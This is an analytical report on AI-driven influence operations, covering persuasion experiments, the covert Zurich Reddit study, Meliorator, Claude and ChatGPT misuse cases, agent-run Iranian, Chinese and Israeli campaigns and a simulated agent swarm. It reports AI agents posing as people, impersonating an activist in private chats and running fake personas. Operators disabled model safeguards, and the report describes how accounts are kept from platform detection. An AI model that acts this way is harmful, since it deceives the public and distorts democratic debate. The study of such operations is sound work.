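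The slowed-down model is probably the better guide to most troll factory work, since a comment under a news story has no room for 37 claims. A model confined to short comments may lose its advantage over a champion debater, but troll factory staff are more like the ordinary online workers, who had about half the effect of the coached debaters. The staff also write to a quota. A program can carry on many conversations at once.

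The last experiment tested whether people would donate to charity. Participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat about something else, the model raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that wealthy organisations could replace the professional persuaders in their text campaigns, rather than just give them better tools.

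### The Reddit experiment

The closest thing to a field trial took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on the forum without the participants' knowledge.

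*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary write-up, describes the method. The software chose posts that it could answer without knowing about recent events and randomly assigned each to one of three treatments. Some replies used only the post. For others, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their past posts. A third group came from a model with extra training on comments that had won deltas. In each case, the software wrote 16 drafts, another model chose one by comparing them in pairs, and an account posted it after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment to prevent harm.

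Personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, replies based on the post alone 17%, and replies in the forum's own style 9%. Human comments won them about 3% of the time, but this is a weak comparison because it covers everyone who replied directly to a post, however carelessly. Even among people who had already earned at least thirty deltas, fewer than one in fifty had a higher success rate than the personalised replies.

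The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it excluded posts that were later deleted. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the success rates would be less than half as high, though the human rate might fall as well. Awarding a delta is also a public courtesy in a forum whose members have asked to hear the other side, and nobody checked whether the posters still held their new views a week later.

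Some of the accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). A victim's testimony may well persuade a reader when the same argument from a stranger would not, so the results don't isolate the effect of the writing's quality. The experiment may be closer to real propaganda, though, because troll factories also use personas.

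The experiment became public in April 2025 and caused an outcry. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the work "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. According to a university statement quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the team then decided "of their own accord" not to publish.

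The researchers withdrew the study because of the deception, and no one had shown that the data were wrong. The study is good evidence that machine-written comments can pass as human in a busy forum and win concessions from people who are not paid to respond. According to the write-up, no user ever voiced a suspicion that the accounts were using AI. But the study can't support the claim that models are three to six times as persuasive as people, or show what happens where nobody has asked for an argument.

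### From paid participants to real readers

Survey participants read the article or held the conversation because they had agreed to and were paid for it. Someone scrolling through a feed may never see a troll factory's post, or may scroll past it in half a second. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and point out that almost all the experiments measure only acceptance.

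Researchers found in their surveys that chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign videos. They then tried to find people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey. One advertisement on Meta's platforms offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (fewer than 1%) wrote at least two messages.

Chen and colleagues also asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would survive in the real world. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The study's best-known result, that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and ordinary advertising $100, is based on the assumptions that videos keep only 1% of their effect outside a survey and that chatbots keep all of it. If videos kept 14%, they would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

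A troll factory can join discussions that are already going on, so it doesn't have to advertise for people to talk to, but its posts still have to be seen. In *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025), Ben Tappin, who also worked on the Hackenburg experiments, argues that the size of the audience usually decides how much a message achieves. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but even a very good message is rarely ten times as persuasive as an average one, so better writing from a model can't make up for a lack of readers. An article that is half as persuasive as another but reaches fifty times as many people will change 25 times as many minds.

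Human-written propaganda, like the model's, loses most of its effect outside the laboratory. An operation deciding whether to keep its writers therefore only needs to know whether a model's text persuades the same readers as well as theirs does, and on the evidence of these experiments, it does. This is compatible with *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), in which Nyhan and colleagues expect lasting, large-scale changes of opinion to remain difficult. They think AI will matter more by making production and monitoring easier for groups with few resources.

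### Repetition and false majorities

Those who answer the sceptics usually argue that small effects can add up. Goldstein and colleagues tested a single article, but note that a propagandist with a language model could show people many articles making the same point in different words, as if from independent sources. The propagandist would certainly have to rely partly on repetition, because the effect of a single conversation wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their British participants again after five to ten months, the effect of talking to a model had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on donations.

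These experiments did not test whether the persuasive effect grows over repeated conversations. Repeating a message can backfire. In a study summarised by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Those who already trusted scientific authority found the messages easier to read each time and became more supportive of action, while those who distrusted it found them more tiring and became less supportive. This would be a problem for an operation trying to convert its opponents, but one that mainly wanted to spread distrust, as the Internet Research Agency did in the United States, might be content with both reactions.

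Comments can also have an effect without persuading anyone individually, if there are enough of them to make an opinion look popular. The Moldovan bots' varied comments would suit this purpose. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) offers some support for the idea. In that experiment, AI agents joined groups of people as ordinary members and changed what the groups agreed on. In some conditions the groups converged strongly and people resisted the agents' wording less, and an outsider might have mistaken the result for ordinary human agreement. However, the groups lacked the separate communities and opinion leaders of a real social network, and agreeing on an expression is different from changing a political view. Chen and colleagues say they did not test flooding social media, but suggest that it may prove cheaper than chatbots.

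## Creating and running the fake accounts

Only some of the work of creating and running fake accounts involves text. Every comment needs an account, and platforms keep removing accounts that look fake, so operators have to register accounts, give them a believable history, keep them active, reply to people in character and replace the ones they lose.

### What keeps a fake account alive

Registering an account takes hardly any writing. A platform asks for an email address and often for a phone number that can receive a code, and it may check whether the location of the user's internet connection matches the country they claim to live in. Anyone who wants to advertise also needs a means of payment. A language model can't supply a phone number or a bank card, but operators can buy them, or a ready-made account.

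Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested the market for fake accounts for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga. In late 2025 a fake account cost, on average, about one euro cent on Instagram or X, 7 to 12 cents on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube or Bluesky, and 72 cents on the Russian network VKontakte. Accounts that could run advertisements cost far more. The researchers also wrote software to open accounts automatically. It worked on four of the six platforms where they tried it, but Facebook and Bluesky suspended the new accounts at once. The centre's price records go back to 2020, so even before ChatGPT existed, operators could buy accounts and avoid much of the work of registering them.

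A language model can write a fake account's biography and a year's worth of posts in minutes, but it can't change the date the account opened or make anyone follow it. Jerry Yu of the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab told NewsGuard, which rates news sources, that fake accounts usually appear about six months before an election and seem apolitical while they gather an audience.

Some operators seem to reuse old accounts instead. Sadek and Turner (2026), in *Pundit by Prompt*, found more than 300 accounts and channels that featured recurring AI-generated presenters or deepfakes of real commentators. Most of the channels dated from 2026, but a few were as old as 2007, and some had deleted their earlier videos and switched to a new subject or presenter. More than 200 of the YouTube channels were gone by the time the research came out, at least some for breaking YouTube's rules. Sadek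 and Turner could not establish that one group ran them all, and some may have existed only to earn money from views.

An account also has to stay active. NewsGuard found 251 accounts in one network that posted during Chinese office hours and paused at lunchtime, and concluded that office workers were probably running them. That is likely, though a program could be scheduled to post at the same times.

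Platforms eventually remove many of these accounts. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought likes, shares and comments from about 30,000 fake accounts and checked five weeks later how many still existed. The seven platforms had removed 50% on average, up from 13% in 2024, but the rate ranged from 4% on TikTok to 96% on VKontakte. These accounts cost almost nothing to replace. Losing a persona with months of posts and a few hundred followers is more serious, because a model can reproduce its voice in a new account but can't bring back its followers.

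### Meliorator

A Russian program called Meliorator automated much of this upkeep. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had seized two internet domains and searched 968 X accounts belonging to a "bot farm", a set of automated accounts under common control. A deputy editor-in-chief at the state broadcaster RT had led the software's development since 2022. In early 2023 an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation with the Kremlin's approval and money. Its members included RT employees, and both the officer and the editor had access to the bot farm. RT's press office replied that farming was "a beloved pastime for millions of Russians", according to CSIS's *A Russian Bot Farm Used AI to Lie to Americans. What Now?* The details about the software and the people behind it come from affidavits supporting the warrants, not from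 a trial.

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), an advisory written with American, Canadian and Dutch partners, explains how Meliorator worked. An operator chose a type of persona, called a "soul", and set whatever characteristics mattered. The software filled in the rest, including location, politics and life story, and registered the account. Personas with complete profiles and generated photographs did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and mainly liked existing posts. The most convincing ones, built from data that a program had collected from the web, gathered followers and repeated other accounts' posts.

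The operator then assigned "thoughts" to a persona or group of personas. These were prepared scenarios, such as sharing a video or commenting on a post. The FBI also found that the software could choose a message's topic and framing to suit the type of persona. Meliorator could answer private messages but generally avoided them, because a conversation requires replies in real time.

Much of what the advisory describes is ordinary automation, although the American authorities stressed the use of AI. Even the personas' names and biographical details came from an existing open-source tool. The personas didn't need much text either. In three of the four examples that the Justice Department published, from October and November 2023, an invented American posted a video of Vladimir Putin. "Ricardo Abbott" of Minneapolis, for instance, posted one in which Putin said that parts of Poland, Ukraine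 and Lithuania had been gifts from Russian forces.

X suspended many of the accounts before the government acted and the rest afterwards. The count of 968 accounts measures the farm's size, but neither the Justice Department's announcement nor the advisory includes figures for views or replies, which would help measure its effect. The farm worked only on X, although its code contained references to Facebook and Instagram.

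Emily Harding of CSIS, a Washington think tank, predicted that within two years a bot could work out which messages appealed most to a small group of people and send them those messages. Less than a year later, Anthropic described a network in which a model chose what each persona did, though it followed the persona's politics and the client's aims.

### A service that let the model choose

The network described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) had more than 100 personas on X and Facebook. It used Claude to decide whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. Claude also wrote the comments in the appropriate language and with the appropriate political slant, wrote prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images.

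According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site citing Anthropic's full report, the service kept a structured record of each persona's characteristics, past interactions and favourite themes, and updated it over time. This kept the persona consistent across both platforms. Ludmila Savchuk could probably remember what her three LiveJournal characters had said, but nobody could do the same for a hundred personas without such records. Personas accused of being bots were supposed to respond with humour or sarcasm.

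There were at least four campaigns, apparently for different clients. They promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticised European regulation, told Europeans about energy security and Iranians about cultural identity, supported Albanian politicians, and praised development projects and political figures in Kenya. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-backed campaigns but could not confirm who had paid for the work.

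People still found the clients, decided what each campaign should say and chose each persona's political views. Anthropic described such systems as semi-autonomous and did not say how many people worked on this one. A hundred accounts would have required ten employees under the Internet Research Agency's leaked target of ten Twitter accounts per employee. The comparison is rough because nobody has published how often the personas posted.

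The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, and none of their content went viral. The first figure counts the accounts the personas approached, and a persona can "engage with" someone by liking a post whose author never notices. It doesn't measure how many people wrote back or changed their minds. The lack of viral posts doesn't prove failure, because the service aimed for long-term contact and pushed fairly moderate opinions.

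### What GoLaxy promised

The claims about GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the Chinese Academy of Sciences, are much bolder. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of the company's internal documents in April 2025. A disgruntled employee had apparently leaked them. Goldstein studied the documents with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who reads Mandarin, and the university later released them as an archive.

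The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, that would follow political debates, build profiles of individuals and answer unwelcome opinions with content tailored to the target. Benson told The Record that the system's personas were realistic, adaptable and far subtler than Russia's in 2016. The company collected about four million posts from X, 1.8 million WeChat articles a day and 10,000 Facebook posts, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). The company also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress.

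The evidence that GoLaxy collected data is much stronger than the evidence that it ran AI personas. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that Doublethink Lab found a database in the files with the careers, party ties, homes and religion of Taiwanese politicians, including President William Lai. The documents also describe real propaganda work. During China's Covid lockdowns, GoLaxy used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise of Chinese policy, without much visible result. In Hong Kong, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts and then spread messages that played down opposition to the 2020 national security law. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, it recommended messages that the company or others could use.

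None of this proves that GoPro ran personas by itself. The New York Times found it unclear whether GoLaxy had used the system to generate and distribute propaganda automatically. Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. If the Hong Kong campaign took place when the security law was new, it came more than two years before ChatGPT's release. The company later said on its website that its public platform used models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, but this does not show what powered the earlier campaigns. GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections.

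*The GoLaxy Documents*, by Goldstein and Benson, presents GoLaxy as deploying AI-driven propaganda at scale. Their essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) describes the company as "already undertaking such operations". Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) is more cautious and fits the evidence better. She reports that the fake accounts researchers identified from the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully autonomous systems were still mostly in testing, and most systems on the Chinese market depended on human operators.

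Ohlberg's evidence includes products sold by GoLaxy's competitors. One company's "smart" commenting system has three main features: monitoring staff, simplifying their tasks and evaluating their performance. It is therefore mainly useful to customers that have staff. Ohlberg also expects generative AI to matter most for foreign campaigns, because Chinese firms are short of staff who know the languages.

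Nobody has measured what GoPro achieved. Former officials and experts disagreed about whether the Taiwanese effort worked. The company's statement that the system had "already produced certain political effects" reads like a sales pitch.

### Two Chinese networks in 2026

Account work looks more mundane in the two Chinese networks that OpenAI exposed in June 2026. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon", the campaign about electricity bills, asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several platforms. OpenAI did not report whether they got the code working. The operators also used ChatGPT to extract usernames, clean up links and format data for worksheets, so somebody was probably still tracking the accounts in a spreadsheet.

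The operators also had ChatGPT draft, edit and polish their work reports. In one report, the team planned to create Facebook personas that people would trust and have them post about daily life, current affairs and work. It would combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements and test different topics on different audiences. The team had studied how Facebook recommends content and handles complaints. Because it expected to lose accounts, it planned to keep backups and separate its accounts' activity so that Facebook would not connect them. The team made these decisions, though ChatGPT may have worded them.

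The operators also invented Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They had ChatGPT write messages from these personas to a YouTuber, urging him to get a former Chinese police officer living in America to talk about the failures of US policy. OpenAI considered the tactic new. The personas needed to convince only the YouTuber, who had his own audience, so it mattered little whether anyone else saw them.

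One user in "Tech and Tariffs", the network that ordered comments in bulk, called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. Related accounts on X falsely complained that hackers had stolen their ChatGPT data, but OpenAI's models did not seem to have written these complaints. OpenAI checked a group of accounts from both sets that had quoted the same post. All of them were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. X suspended them without OpenAI's help.

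OpenAI put the Tech and Tariffs campaign in Category One, the lowest on the Breakout Scale, and found that most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. It gave Data Center Bandwagon no category but found no sign that the campaign had spread beyond its own accounts. In both campaigns, people chose the subjects, identities and targets, and used the model for the writing and some clerical work.

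### Words and choices

Besides writing comments, someone who runs a persona spends much of their time reading the feed, finding posts worth answering and judging whether the persona would care about them. If a model writes the comments but a person does everything else, each extra account takes up more of that person's day. If software also picks the posts, one person can run many more accounts, at least until somebody needs to check what the accounts are doing.

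Running fake accounts takes more than automatic posting. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues connected ChatGPT and an image generator to a commercial publishing service. Once set up, the system posted to all seven of their test platforms without human intervention. But the researchers had described in advance what sort of post they wanted, and the system published on a schedule without having to judge anyone else's posts. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University study, describes a network on X that posts only replies. Its accounts don't respond when somebody answers them, and their posts typically get several dozen views each.

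Before language models, software could make some of a persona's choices if an operator had written rules for them. Meliorator's scenarios worked this way. Rules are cheap to run and predictable, but they tend to fail on posts that nobody planned for. For example, the Moldovan bots that blamed Maia Sandu for the rain in Comrat were following instructions to find a new post and comment on it. The influence-for-hire service had Claude assess each post, and Claude could choose to ignore it. Experienced operators ignore most of what they read, and a persona that does the same looks more like a person.

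Live conversation requires even more of these choices, because the other person can say anything. Meliorator mostly avoided private messages, but a newer operation used them deliberately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk politics with his contacts, who apparently did not know that AI was involved. The agent kept lasting memory files, so it could continue producing material without someone directing each session. It made many of the choices an operator would make, but the organisation added people to supervise it, with a committee to approve content and a review process that ran from correctors up to managers.

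Language models can also reduce the work of running fake accounts by writing the software that runs them, without playing any persona. In the same report, Anthropic traced a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics to an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri. The company used Claude to build a system that managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X and gave each one a period of harmless activity before using it. A person set the number of artificial views for each target, and one request was for a million views on the account of Malaysia's prime minister. Meliorator had managed a similar number of accounts, but RT's editor needed several developers to create it. In the BBS operation, Claude took over programmers' work, and ordinary software did the work of account staff.

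Running more accounts has not brought these operations a larger audience. Anthropic placed the Malaysian platform in Category Two and found no evidence that it had spread into real communities. The platform's dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one official, but those numbers came from the operators' own tools and included engagement from the fake accounts. A French advertising agency's network of about 70 invented news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts got the same rating. Most of the network's articles that Anthropic examined attracted little visible engagement from real readers.

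## Campaigns run from start to finish by AI agents

In the operations covered so far, people or ordinary software still did part of the routine work. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) describes campaigns in which AI agents did nearly all of it. The article is the strongest evidence that language models can replace a troll factory's staff, although it relies mostly on unnamed sources.

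### What the officials described

The sources were US officials not authorised to speak publicly and security researchers who knew about the campaigns. Investigators attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and two Israeli campaigns to private companies.

The operators downloaded open-weight Chinese models and, in most cases, switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from opening fake accounts or manipulating online discussions. They then built agents on these models. Hundreds of these agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics and current events, and coordinated their messages.

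The article's phrase "minimal human interaction" refers to these stages, from opening accounts to coordinating posts. Somebody first had to choose an audience, prepare the model and build the agents. The Express Tribune's *Iran, China used AI agents in novel influence campaigns* (2026), a news agency's summary of the article, says agents handled "nearly the entire process", which is probably a better description than "every stage". The officials also made a fairly narrow claim to novelty, saying it was one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled all these stages.

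The Iranian campaign worried the officials most, according to a reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). Its accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They spread popular memes and views hostile to the Republican Party and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. The accounts were active in the first half of 2026, and nearly 80,000 people followed them.

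The accounts' total of 80,000 followers is far more than the Chinese accounts OpenAI checked in June had. If most of the 80,000 were real people, agents can do some of the slow work of building an audience. But the total may count a person once for each account they followed, and fake accounts often follow each other.

Meta's August report offers some support. The company said it had seen a "technically significant development" in bad actors' use of AI, and it identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns without giving details. The report may not be independent evidence, because Meta may well have been describing the same campaigns, which technology companies helped to trace.

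### IntelEye's accounts

Frenkel and colleagues called the campaigns crude. The campaign by the Israeli company IntelEye best illustrates what that could mean. Former employees of NSO Group, a spyware firm blacklisted by the United States, founded IntelEye in Tel Aviv in 2023. A US security official said that its AI agents had created thousands of accounts on the same four platforms and used them to respond to posts about Israel's coming national elections. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

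The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarised a different account from IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek. Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and handed them to agents running on a DeepSeek model. The agents commented on posts to boost engagement, he said, without much success. He called the work defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns.

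If Sellek is right, the agents did not open the accounts, and at least one of the campaigns was less automatic than the officials thought. At the prices that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found in late 2025, 10,000 accounts on these platforms would have cost about €100 to €1,200. An outside observer could easily mistake bought accounts for newly created ones. But a company that denies running influence campaigns has a reason to play down what its agents did.

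In both versions, agents run the accounts. Each Internet Research Agency employee ran ten accounts, so 1,000 accounts would have needed a hundred people, though this comparison doesn't measure what the accounts achieved.

IntelEye's agents posted both for and against Netanyahu, as one might expect in a test, but the Internet Research Agency also ran left-wing and right-wing personas at the same time. The posts don't show whether IntelEye was running an experiment. In either case, its agents were commenting in a real election debate. "Crude" seems a fair description, since nine-tenths of the accounts did not work and the comments achieved little.

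### From CounterCloud to a laptop

In 2023, a developer using the pseudonym Nea Paw built CounterCloud, a system that answered Russian and Chinese criticism of the United States with machine-written posts and articles, complete with invented journalists. Paw showed the results to the magazine Wired but did not release them publicly. Wired reported in its headline that building such a system costs $400. CounterCloud showed that software could choose what to answer and write the answer, but the project did not test whether it could keep accounts running on a real platform or attract readers.

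CounterCloud used OpenAI's technology, so OpenAI could have shut it off. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small models running on the user's own computer could do similar work. He gave four models eight political personas, each with an ideology, a style, a tone and an attitude to other people's arguments. One was far right, aggressive and sarcastic, and another was moderate, empathetic and motivational. Each model used each persona in 180 discussions from r/changemyview, the forum that the Zurich researchers used. It replied once to the original post and once to the comment that had changed the poster's mind, which gave 11,520 replies in total.

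Qwen3, one of the four models, also acted as the judge. It scored each reply from 1 to 5 for style, tone and political stance, and these scores were averaged to measure persona fidelity. The four models had similar scores, typically between 4.1 and 4.3. Qwen3 gave its own replies the lowest scores, so it doesn't seem to have been biased towards them. But no person checked the scores, and human readers might have noticed things that Qwen3 missed.

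Olejnik also found that the personas became more ideological when they answered an opposing argument. He scored each reply as 0.6A + 0.3I + 0.1M, where A (1 to 5) is how well the reply matches the ideology, I (1 to 5) is how forcefully it expresses it, and M is 1 if the reply contains typical markers of that ideology and 0 otherwise. The average score rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points, depending on the model. Because each extra point of forcefulness adds 0.3 to the score, the personas may have become more forceful without matching their ideology more closely. The share of replies from far-left and far-right personas that counted as extreme rose from 42–64% to 69–85%.

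None of the models refused a request. This is compatible with the officials' statement that operators had to switch off safeguards, because Olejnik asked only for partisan comments, which a model can't easily tell from ordinary debate. Opening a fake account is a more obvious misuse. The models were worse at keeping to the requested length of about 300 characters. Depending on the model, between 3% and 25% of replies to the original post were within 20% of it.

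Olejnik lists five parts that an automatic operation needs: a capable model, well-designed personas, memory, rules for choosing what to do, and a connection to the platforms. His experiment tested the first two. Each reply stood alone, so the models needed no memory of a persona's earlier comments, and they did not post anything. The experiment is good evidence that an operator can produce consistent partisan comments without a hosted model, but much weaker evidence that influence operations can already run themselves.

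In *AI Propaganda Factories* (2025), a summary for King's College London, Olejnik says he ran the tests on a powerful laptop. He also predicted that states might deploy such systems widely as early as 2026. The New York Times published its article a year and a day later.

### The argument about swarms

An agent that only runs accounts is doing the job of one operator. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in Science, argue that many agents working together could do things that a human workforce can't. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

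1. keeps persistent identities and a memory;
2. pursues shared goals while varying its tone and content;
3. adapts in real time to people's responses and to the platform;
4. needs little human oversight;
5. can work across several platforms.

The September campaigns reportedly coordinated their messages, worked on four platforms and needed little oversight. Other operations had some of the remaining features. The agent that took over an Iranian activist's conversations kept memory files, and in Anthropic's influence-for-hire case a model chose the response to each post. It is much harder to find one operation that clearly had all five features.

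Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm would persuade people by affecting what seems normal, because people adjust their opinions to those of their peers more than to evidence. When a hundred people reach the same view separately, that is a reason to take it seriously. A reader who can't tell that one operator controls a hundred accounts will treat them as a hundred people, although they represent at most one person's opinion. A swarm could also post the same message in communities that normally disagree, with different wording in each, so that it seemed to have support on all sides.

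There is some experimental evidence that a false majority can change people's opinions, including the shift in groups' agreements when AI agents joined them. The political consequences are more speculative. Schroeder and colleagues call these "conditional claims" and expect the harm to depend on how platforms recommend content and whether the platforms profit from fake engagement. They also say that people may become more sceptical or move to smaller communities, which would reduce the effect.

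Schroeder and colleagues first posted the article in June 2025, before the September campaigns came to light. Models could already write persuasive text by then, and fabricated videos had appeared in several elections. The article also describes a pro-Russian network of websites that seemed to exist mainly to get its articles into AI companies' training data. Most of the other abilities the article describes for the swarm were forecasts. One was that a single adversary could run thousands of AI personas, and IntelEye came close a year later, even by Sellek's lower figure.

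Another forecast was that swarms might run millions of small experiments, comparing versions of a message and spreading the winners. Agents can easily write millions of versions, but most operations don't have a large enough audience to find out which is best. Suppose 1% of viewers like one version of a post and 1.2% like another. By the usual statistical standards, an operator would need about 43,000 views of each version to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The reply network in *Digital Yard Signs* typically got several dozen views per post.

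Schroeder and colleagues cite the Internet Research Agency as an example of the limits of human labour. In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm of AI agents could post more and change tactics faster. But if the agency's main problem was that it mostly reached the same small group, faster posting would help only if the agents also got into new communities, and their ability to do that was also a forecast.

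### A simulated campaign

Outsiders can't see how a real swarm makes its decisions, so Schroeder and colleagues recommend studying simulated ones. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) does this with an imitation of X. The team is mostly at the University of Southern California, and The Web Conference 2026 accepted the paper.

The simulation had 50 agents, all run on the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these 40 agents leaned towards the campaign's views and half leaned against them. In each of 50 rounds, agents saw up to 100 posts, half from accounts they followed and half from random other accounts, and could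 post, comment, re-share or follow. A random draw decided which actions they took, and the model wrote the content.

The researchers compared three conditions and ran each one three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and each made three recommendations, which a separate agent combined into a ranked list of five strategies.

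| Measure | Goal only | Knew teammates | Agreed strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Density of links between operators | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Overlap in the posts that operators re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
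| Ordinary agents' re-shares per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |

Density is the fraction of possible links that exist, so it would be 1 if every operator had interacted with every other. To measure overlap, the researchers turned each operator's re-shares into a list of numbers, giving less weight to posts that many operators had re-shared. They then calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, which is 0 when two operators re-shared none of the same posts and 1 when their lists match. Ordinary agents scored 0.11 for overlap.

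Orlando and colleagues emphasise that the operators coordinated almost as well when they knew their teammates as when they planned together. This is true of the links between them, but knowing the teammates produced less than half of the total improvement in overlap and use of the hashtag. The paper also says that the operators had no explicit guidelines for coordination, while its appendix says that the prompt naming their teammates included "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the improvement may come from those instructions.

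The first condition is perhaps more surprising, because 82% of the operators' re-shares went to teammates even though nobody had told them who their teammates were. If they had chosen evenly among the other 49 agents, the figure would have been about 18%. They probably recognised each other by the hashtag, which at first only operators used. A shared goal and a recognisable label were enough to produce most of the coordination, and anyone running a campaign can supply both in one prompt.

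The campaign also reached further among the ordinary agents when the operators were better organised, but not among a wider range of them. Operators still received about one comment for every three posts.

These results show how agents behave towards each other but give little evidence about people. The ordinary users were copies of the same model as the operators, and a model may be unusually likely to respond favourably to text it generated. The researchers point out that re-sharing a hashtag isn't the same as believing in the campaign. Operators made up a fifth of the population, far more than any real campaign could expect on X. The simulation also did not include any attempt by the platform to remove fake accounts.

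Ballon (2026) says in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later got consistent results with 500 agents. That answers the objection about size but none of the others. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that such campaigns were "already technically possible", which seems right for coordination between agents.

### More propaganda and more influence

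In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026), Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, separates two questions that warnings about AI often combine. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but whether those campaigns influence public opinion is still an open question. Lawfare published the analysis less than three weeks after the New York Times article.

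Nearly all the evidence from the September campaigns concerns production, such as the officials' counts of agents, accounts and platforms. The Iranian accounts' 80,000 followers indicate a possible audience, but not that anyone changed their mind. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) had found something similar in *Cheap Tricks*, before agents became common. Researchers had expected generative AI to make influence operations more sophisticated, but the clearest change was that they produced more content, faster.

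A change of opinion may be the wrong test for some operations. Linvill and Warren, who sorted the Internet Research Agency's Twitter accounts into types, now direct Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their newer research starts from the idea that Russian operations rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Linvill and Warren followed invented stories about Volodymyr Zelensky through social media and into Google searches. By that standard, the Iranian agents were right to tag journalists and politicians, because one reporter who takes up a subject can get thousands of people talking about it, though a tagged reporter may not respond.

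DiResta's distinction matters more for judging how dangerous these campaigns are than for judging whether agents replace staff. The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people, but its 2016 campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If agents allowed a tenth of the staff to run an equally ineffective campaign, they would still have replaced the other nine-tenths.

### The work left to people

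People chose the targets in all of the reported campaigns. Someone in Iran decided to address Americans and attack the Republican Party, and someone at IntelEye picked the Israeli elections. People also selected the models, disabled their safeguards and connected them to the platforms. Even in Olejnik's fully automatic system, a person sets the objectives and rules. In the simulation, the researchers supplied the goal and the hashtag.

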